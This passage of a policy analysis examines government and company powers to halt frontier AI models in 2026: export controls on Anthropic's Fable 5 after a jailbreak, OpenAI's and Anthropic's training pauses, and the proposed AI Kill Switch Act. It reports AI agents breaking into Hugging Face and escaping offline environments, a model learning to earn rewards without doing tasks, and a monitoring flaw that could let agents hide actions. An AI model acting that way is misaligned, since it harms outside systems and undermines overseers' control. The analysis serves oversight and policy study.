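After the veto, Newsom asked a group of AI experts for recommendations. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Economic Security Project, whose affiliate co-sponsored both bills, says that SB 53 followed the experts' recommendations and had support from AI companies.

SB 53 focuses on transparency. According to a summary by the California Legislature (2025), large developers with revenues above $500 million must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law also sets up a system for reporting serious safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. The summary mentions no shutdown capability and no duty for cluster operators to identify customers, keep records about them or be able to cut them off. SB 53 does keep one of SB 1047's computing provisions, CalCompute,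 a plan for a public cluster that would give researchers and others cheaper access to chips.

New York's RAISE Act also regulates developers, and it probably contains none of SB 1047's duties for cluster operators. The same is likely true of Illinois's SB 315, though less certain. If so, a cloud provider's power to stop a customer's run in these states still depends on its contract, as it did before SB 1047.

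## June 2026: the US government takes two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market using export-control law, which normally governs what American companies may send abroad, rather than any of the powers these bills would have created. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone until the department lifted the order on 30 June.

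### The release and Amazon's report

Anthropic released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on Tuesday, 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that might help an attacker.

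Before the launch, Anthropic, outside testers, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that the government hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

But some officials were already uneasy. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before the release. The Post also reported that officials had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic was also still fighting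 the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk.

Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

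Amazon has not confirmed the calls. Its spokesperson said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company keeps such discussions private. The wording implies that the government asked first, and Nolan (2026) cites a Politico source who said the same. Anthropic later confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026).

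### Ninety minutes' notice

Many news reports repeated the claim that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. The claim comes from one or more unnamed people on Anthropic's side, and Anthropic's public statements don't mention it. The known times on Friday, 12 June, put it in context.

| Time in Washington | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | An unnamed official |
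| 1 pm | Officials call to give Anthropic 90 minutes | An unnamed Anthropic source |
| 5.21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| 9.26 pm | AWS announces that it is revoking access | A copy of its status notice |
| About 10 pm | Users lose Fable 5 | News reports |

If the claim is accurate, the 90-minute deadline applied to an oral demand and expired at 2.30 pm, almost three hours before the letter came. Anthropic let that deadline pass and switched the models off about four and a half hours after the letter. Because the letter took effect immediately, any company that needed time to comply would technically have been late.

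The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Its source said the 1 pm call was the first indication of a national security threat, and that officials gave no details. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Unnamed officials told Politico that the export controls were a last resort. Both sides agree that Anthropic kept the models available after officials told it to take them down. It complied only when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an order backed by civil and criminal penalties.

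### How the cloud platforms responded

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Anthropic's models. Amazon said in a notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) gives the time of the notice, about half an hour before users lost Fable 5. Anthropic's older models stayed available on Bedrock, the Amazon service that sells access to AI models.

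Anthropic promised on 30 June to restore the models on Google's and Microsoft's platforms, so both companies had evidently removed them too. Amazon had restored Fable 5 on Bedrock by 1 July, when a developer tested it for Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

Commerce therefore seems to have needed only one letter, to Anthropic, to reach every platform that sold the models. It didn't have to order a cloud provider to act against a customer, and no provider had to decide whether its contract allowed a suspension. This worked because Anthropic hadn't published the weights, so the models ran only on servers that it or its business partners controlled.

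### Amazon as host, investor and informant

Amazon supplied much of Anthropic's computing power, sold its models and, according to GeekWire, had invested $13 billion in it since 2023. Despite that stake, Amazon told both Anthropic and the government about the flaw. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. He took less of a risk than a provider that cuts off a customer's machines, because a warning doesn't obviously breach a contract and leaves the decision to someone else.

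There is no sign that Amazon withdrew computing power from Anthropic or used its right to suspend a customer. Amazon's terms would arguably have allowed it to suspend Anthropic on security grounds, unless the unpublished contract between them rules that out.

Amazon's role as Anthropic's cloud provider also had little to do with the discovery. Its researchers found the flaw by using the finished model, which was available to any customer, not by examining billing records or network traffic. During a training run, there would have been no product to test. The episode is therefore weak evidence that cloud providers could detect a dangerous run, though it shows that a provider may be able to contact senior officials directly.

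### The "is informed" letter

Export rules usually list which goods need a licence and for which countries. With an "is informed" letter, Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for transactions that the general rules might not cover. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to American chip companies to stop sales to particular Chinese customers, sometimes before issuing a public rule. Commerce can issue the letters quickly because it doesn't have to consult the public. Kessler told the House committee that it also doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

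Commerce never published its letter to Anthropic, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Lutnick cited two provisions in the letter. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the regulations under that Act, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

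The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for that concern. But it finds no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

Treating access to a model as an export was also new. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that using cloud software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought existing law didn't cover it.

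The government could answer that a foreign company can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities, by training another model on its replies to huge numbers of questions. The Harvard essay questions this argument because the regulations don't count giving a foreign national in the US a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though an expert could use that code to work out the original source code.

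*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another argument, that an answer that helped somebody operate a cyberweapon might qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein called the legal basis "plausible" shortly before the letter became public. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

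Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide whether the order was lawful.

### How serious the flaw was

Sacks claimed that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it. Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks.

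Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws the model had found in other software as few, minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

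Two outside security specialists largely agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thinks defenders need this kind of help from AI models. Andrew Morris, the founder of GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that the results were "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

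Their comments concern what the jailbreak had produced so far, but officials also seem to have worried about what the underlying model could do if somebody found a better jailbreak. Anthropic expects that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. If so, a minor bypass could still be an early warning. But Anthropic objects that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". An unnamed official told Axios that the government didn't regard other models as national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. That would explain why Commerce restricted only Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why a flaw that exposed no special abilities justified withdrawing the model.

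Anthropic's past publicity made its position harder to defend. The company had called an earlier version of Mythos too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports security researcher Peter Girnus's view that a company that keeps promoting its product as a weapon can expect a government to believe it eventually.

### Anthropic's foreign staff

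The order also covered people inside Anthropic. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under this rule, so employees with green cards presumably kept their access, while colleagues on work visas lost it. American staff could legally keep using both models internally even though the public couldn't.

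Axios reported that the order had immediate effects because many foreign-born employees needed the models for their work. Anthropic's two public statements on the order don't mention any interruption to training or research. The order applied to two finished models, so Anthropic could still train others, and the barred employees could still use Claude Opus 4.8. Some projects probably slowed. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, speculated that people worried about AI risk might welcome the order for that reason.

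A similar order could do much more damage if Commerce named a model still in training. Rozenshtein considers the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, because they are the technology itself, and employees who work on them directly have access to more than the model's answers. The legal case for barring foreign staff from an unfinished model's weights would therefore be stronger than the case for cutting off foreign customers. The run could continue with American staff, but a large run breaks down every few hours, and it might suffer badly if many of the engineers who knew how to repair it were suddenly locked out.

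### What had changed by 30 June

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend after the order, but by Tuesday, 16 June, the talks were deadlocked. According to press accounts, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 remained for another four days.

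By the time they ended, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also interrupts harmless programming work more often than the old safeguards did. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong".

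Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to reserve a large amount of computing power for government testing and research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The criteria would include how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, and how many different attacks it helps with. Anthropic would presumably have given Amazon's finding a low score by those criteria.

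In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks" (ITPro, *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*). It's hard to tell how much the new classifier contributed to his decision, because the government may have wanted time to strengthen its own defences as much as it wanted a fix. On the night of the order, an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model would have to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened them.

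### Licensing without a statute

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to voluntarily share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. After the letter, an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. An unnamed person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not defy the White House.

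Some evidence supports that prediction. On 26 June another developer, evidently OpenAI, released new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and gave it the partners' names. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed outside the voluntary process.

Developers have no published standard for judging whether a model will need approval. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control that applies equally to every company. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

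Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a statute requiring the process to be fair, transparent and based on technical facts. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for such a power, along with protection against political favouritism. In its share prospectus that autumn, Anthropic warned investors that similar government actions could happen again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

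## July to September 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic pause their own training

The June order cut off customers' access to two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Over the next three months, although no government ordered them to, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training because their models had reached outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI stopped twice, for about two weeks in the summer and for at most 11 days in September. Anthropic suspended only the training tasks it considered riskiest.

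### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents through an internal cybersecurity test, with some safeguards switched off to measure what they could do. The agents had apparently inferred that Hugging Face held material that would help them pass. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The attack led members of Congress to propose an AI Kill Switch Act.

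OpenAI had several earlier opportunities to stop the test, according to the incident report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Event | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to a cybersecurity test | Nothing, because on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service | The service and, until 7 July, cybersecurity tests |
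| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | The test the agents were taking |
| 23 July | OpenAI locks down the prototype's weights | All known work with that family of models |
| 25 July | OpenAI extends the halt | All training and inference of the prototype and models derived from it |
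| 29 July | Staff find another model of the same family still running | That model |

The staff on duty on 27 June could presumably have ended the test, but they misjudged how serious the alert was. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. It learned of its own role partly by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

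After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI took six days to stop all training of the prototype, and another four to stop a related model it had missed. A developer can end a single job with one command, but to stop a whole family of models it first has to find everywhere they are running. OpenAI is now building tools that let staff halt tests across the company by model or type of task.

OpenAI also asked outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not include the decision of 27 June.

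### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI first paused frontier models beyond the prototype, wherever models in its research clusters could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided job by job which work could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI made this public on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which does not give exact dates for the two weeks.

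By then the two weeks were over, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It started that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), 39 days after linking its agents to the attack. That post describes the run as "restarted", but the earlier one calls it "planned", so it's unclear whether any training took place before the hold. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

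Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was continuing smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products during the pause. OpenAI did not mention a halt to pretraining in either of its posts, so pretraining probably continued too. By the categories used at the start, OpenAI stopped much of its reinforcement learning and some internal use, but not public deployment.

OpenAI hasn't said who decided to pause. During the investigation, its teams reported to executive leadership, which also receives advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told TIME the pause wasn't a response to a single incident. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, he said the most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while advancing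 faster than the company expected. In the incident report, OpenAI promises to clarify who may pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves, which suggests staff had been unsure.

Before restarting a job, OpenAI required better isolation from the internet and wider monitoring. It also wanted more evidence that the models behaved as intended. Under its new rules, a severe alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

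On 7 August, during the pause, OpenAI said that Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI delayed Astra and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, based on its own tests, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, but decided that its safeguards were good enough to end the delay and allow a release.

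### The wider pause in September

On 20 September, an agent in another training run reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI's monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes, and an employee began investigating three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, relaying a report in Fortune, says that the automatic mechanism meant to end the run failed and engineers had to stop it by hand. If the August rule applied to this alert, the engineers missed the 30-minute limit by about two hours.

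OpenAI then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Before restarting, it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out further red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the safeguards, according to the company report quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed other unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. That may have added to the pressure, but in its report OpenAI attributes the pause to the incident of 20 September.

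For the red-teaming, OpenAI had groups of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents escaped by several routes, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to the company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count must start on 20 September, when OpenAI had stopped only the affected run. If the wider pause began when OpenAI announced it on 25 September, it lasted six days.

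OpenAI has restarted frontier model training without internet access, and will keep that restriction until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It also abandoned the run that had caused the trouble and planned to replace it with a new one. OpenAI presumably still has the old run's checkpoints, so it could have continued that run but chose not to.

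OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). By then, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before it reached customers.

### Anthropic's narrower pauses

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases among its own tests. It found three in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and reported them on 30 July. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left an internet connection open. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident in its own testing of Mythos 5.

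Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its internal ones. For several weeks, it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August. Some environments still needed a manual check, and others were waiting for an improved classifier. For internal cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators could resume only under new rules, such as checking that an environment is sealed before using it.

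The post doesn't say who at Anthropic ordered the pauses, and it describes no halt to pretraining or customer service. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published twelve days earlier, reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's pause was smaller, but it stopped some training for longer than OpenAI's two weeks.

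Anthropic had also intervened in its training before the incidents. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. They discarded three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned the habit. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them and removed those until they were fixed. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, much as OpenAI's on-call staff had underestimated the warnings they received.

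### What the cloud providers noticed

Neither company credits a cloud provider or data-centre operator with detecting a problem or helping to stop a run, although some of the affected OpenAI systems ran in a public cloud. OpenAI's alerts came from its own monitoring tools, and Hugging Face discovered the break-in on its own systems.

A provider would have had trouble recognising it. The agents were models running on chips OpenAI had already paid for, so chip-hours and power draw would have looked normal. Outgoing internet traffic might have been a clue, but only to a provider that knew which machines were meant to be offline. OpenAI, by contrast, could read the agents' reasoning and see which tools they used. It estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

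The pauses might have been just as hard to see from outside, because a cluster that switches from training to serving customers keeps drawing power.

### What an idle cluster costs

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies a cost of $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million over two weeks. That is about a seventh of what Grok 4 cost to train.

A developer can reduce this loss by using the chips for inference. If 70 per cent of them serve customers during the pause and earn $2 an hour each, while the rest stand idle, the loss falls to $1.44 million a day, or about $20 million over two weeks. If each working chip earned more than $2.86 an hour, the income would cover the rent for the whole cluster. The chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning are the easiest to reassign because they are already running a model. Anthropic could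 probably put them to use quickly, because it has more customer demand than computing capacity. A developer that also suspends internal use of its best models, as OpenAI did in September, has fewer ways to use the spare chips.

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, as much as leaving the example cluster idle for one to three days. The safeguards that followed may cost more than the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors. If half of the 100,000 chips ran monitored models, monitoring would require the equivalent of another 10,000 chips, at $480,000 a day. After 140 days, it would have cost as much as the two idle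 weeks.

A developer that pauses training for two weeks can earn income by using its chips for inference, but it still loses two weeks to a competitor that keeps training.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Anthropic argued that pausing alone to put safety measures in place wouldn't stop a developer's competitors from going ahead. Under the new policy, it promises to delay development only if it considers itself the leading AI developer and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant, according to Security Careers Help, a website that relays TIME's account. Anthropic also promised to be more open about risks and to match or exceed its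 competitors' safety efforts.

The argument is reasonable for a long pause. If Anthropic had stopped for a year while other companies continued, they would have built the most advanced models, and Anthropic would have had less influence over how the industry handled them. The argument is weaker for a short pause. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer and still had Astra ready for release by early September.

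The new conditions are also easy to avoid. When several developers are close together, each can sincerely believe that another is ahead, so none has to pause. Anthropic suspended some of its training that summer though no promise required it to. A binding promise would matter more for a pause that lasted months and made the company lose its position, and the company would also be least likely to choose such a pause freely. Some of Anthropic's leaders have signed a letter calling for industry-wide coordination, which would address the problem of pausing alone.

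OpenAI and Anthropic also judged for themselves when it was safe to resume, and outsiders could check little of this. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI announced the end of its September pause on 23 October, 22 days after it had resumed training.

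## Laws that order the developer to stop: the AI Kill Switch Act and the EU AI Act

In the summer of 2026, no American law clearly allowed an official to order a halt to training, so OpenAI and Anthropic could decide for themselves whether to pause. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a model. In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act already lets the European Commission have a model taken off the market, and the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Both measures deal mainly with models that customers can use, and neither clearly lets a government stop a training run.

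Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) links the bill to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. But the text on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. Lieu therefore seems to have drafted the bill without knowing about the attack, which may be why the bill fits it so poorly.

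### Which companies the bill covers

H.R. 9917 applies to companies that earn a lot of money from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 50 million H100-hours, or about three weeks on the example cluster of 100,000 H100s. The test is based on the compute used to develop a system, so experiments before the final run might count too.

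The company must also operate the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer it to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The revenue test could exclude the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, Anthropic would have had no duties for Fable 5 until January 2027, and by then it might have been selling a more capable model. DHS could avoid this by treating a family of models as one system. The bill requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year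 after.

A developer that only publishes a model's weights for download might also be exempt, because a download isn't obviously a hosted service. A cloud company that ran the same model for paying customers could be covered if it earned enough from doing so.

### What a covered company must be able to do

Within the same 90 days, DHS would have to issue rules through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A covered company would need the technical ability to stop the system from running inference, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk, and shut the system down. These abilities all concern running a model, and the bill doesn't mention training runs, clusters or data centres.

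When writing the rules, DHS would have to consider milder measures for when there was a credible risk of an incident. A company might slow the model down, disable one of its capabilities, or move an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, due 180 days after enactment, three months later than the binding rules.

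### When DHS could give an order

DHS could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other three kinds don't require harm: interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

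The last definition is broad. It includes a system that alters its safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. Read literally, it might also include a coding assistant that switches off a permission check to finish a task faster. But DHS could hardly shut down a model for that alone, because the bill requires orders to be proportionate to the incident.

But under H.R. 9917, DHS would have to wait until a model had done something wrong, however dangerous its known abilities were. Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak in Fable 5 probably wouldn't have qualified as an incident, since a jailbreak is something people do to a model, and nobody has publicly shown that this one caused damage on the required scale. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability wouldn't have qualified either.

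The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) points out that this may exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test with an unreleased OpenAI model. DHS could reply that the test ended when the agents broke into another company's systems. The bill's definition of red-teaming would support that argument, because it requires a controlled environment. However, the bill doesn't define structured testing or address systems that escape from a test.

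### The order, the appeal and the fines

DHS would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order, but it wouldn't need their agreement. The company would then have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users and operators where it could, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other technical evidence. With the weights preserved, the company could put the model back into service later.

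The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If DHS didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order, and it doesn't require DHS to lift the order once the danger has passed.

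DHS could fine a company up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order, and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The higher fine is about a fifth of what Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI each day for computing power. A developer that earned more than $20 million a day from a model might be tempted to keep it running, particularly as DHS could impose the fine only after a hearing. But DHS could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order, and a company is less likely to defy a judge.

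### Three situations

Suppose a developer that already sells AI models is training a new one, and the new model gets past the restrictions on its training environment, as an OpenAI agent did on 20 September. The exclusion for testing may not apply, because a training run isn't a test in the ordinary sense, even though a grader scores the model's attempts.

It's less clear whether the bill covers the new model. The developer is a covered company because of the models it sells, and the definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of its computing power. Read separately, these definitions would cover an unreleased model once its development had used $100 million of compute. But a company is covered only if it offers "such technology" to others and earns money from it, which suggests that its duties apply only to the systems it sells. Broadband Breakfast interprets the bill this way.

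Even on the wider reading, none of the listed actions would clearly stop pretraining, which involves neither users nor inference in the usual sense. An order to stop inference could halt reinforcement learning, which requires inference. DHS might also argue that it can order any kind of training to stop, since the bill provides only that an order "may include" the listed actions. A court could well disagree, because courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the examples beside it, and these examples all concern models in use.

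The bill works best when a developer serves a finished model to customers itself. DHS could order the developer to stop all inference, including use by its own staff, whether it owned the machines or rented them. The supplier of the machines wouldn't need to act. The bill wouldn't prevent the developer from then using the same chips to train another model.

If another company's cloud platform also sells the model, as Amazon's Bedrock sells Claude, DHS might have to send separate orders to the developer and the cloud company. Amazon offers Claude to third parties and hosts it on its own service, so it would probably count as a covered company if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. That total might depend on whether DHS counted everything customers paid or only the fee Amazon kept. If Amazon weren't covered, DHS could order Anthropic to end access, and Anthropic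 would have to ask Amazon to remove the model. Amazon complied with such a request from Anthropic in June, but H.R. 9917 wouldn't require it to.

Amazon would have these duties because it sells the model. A company that only rents out machines or runs a building would have none, so the duties wouldn't apply to CoreWeave for supplying OpenAI with servers or to Crusoe for operating a data centre. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required cluster operators to be able to shut a customer down. The bill would let DHS subpoena a supplier's records during an investigation, but not order the supplier to turn off the machines if a developer defied an emergency order.

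### Objections to a kill switch

A government could misuse this power to punish a company it disliked. Earlier in 2026, a federal judge found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The vague definition of loss of control would make it easier to find a pretext. The requirements for proportionality, consultation and a report to Congress provide some protection, but Lieu and Moran could have added more by giving orders an expiry date or letting the company put its case before the order took effect.

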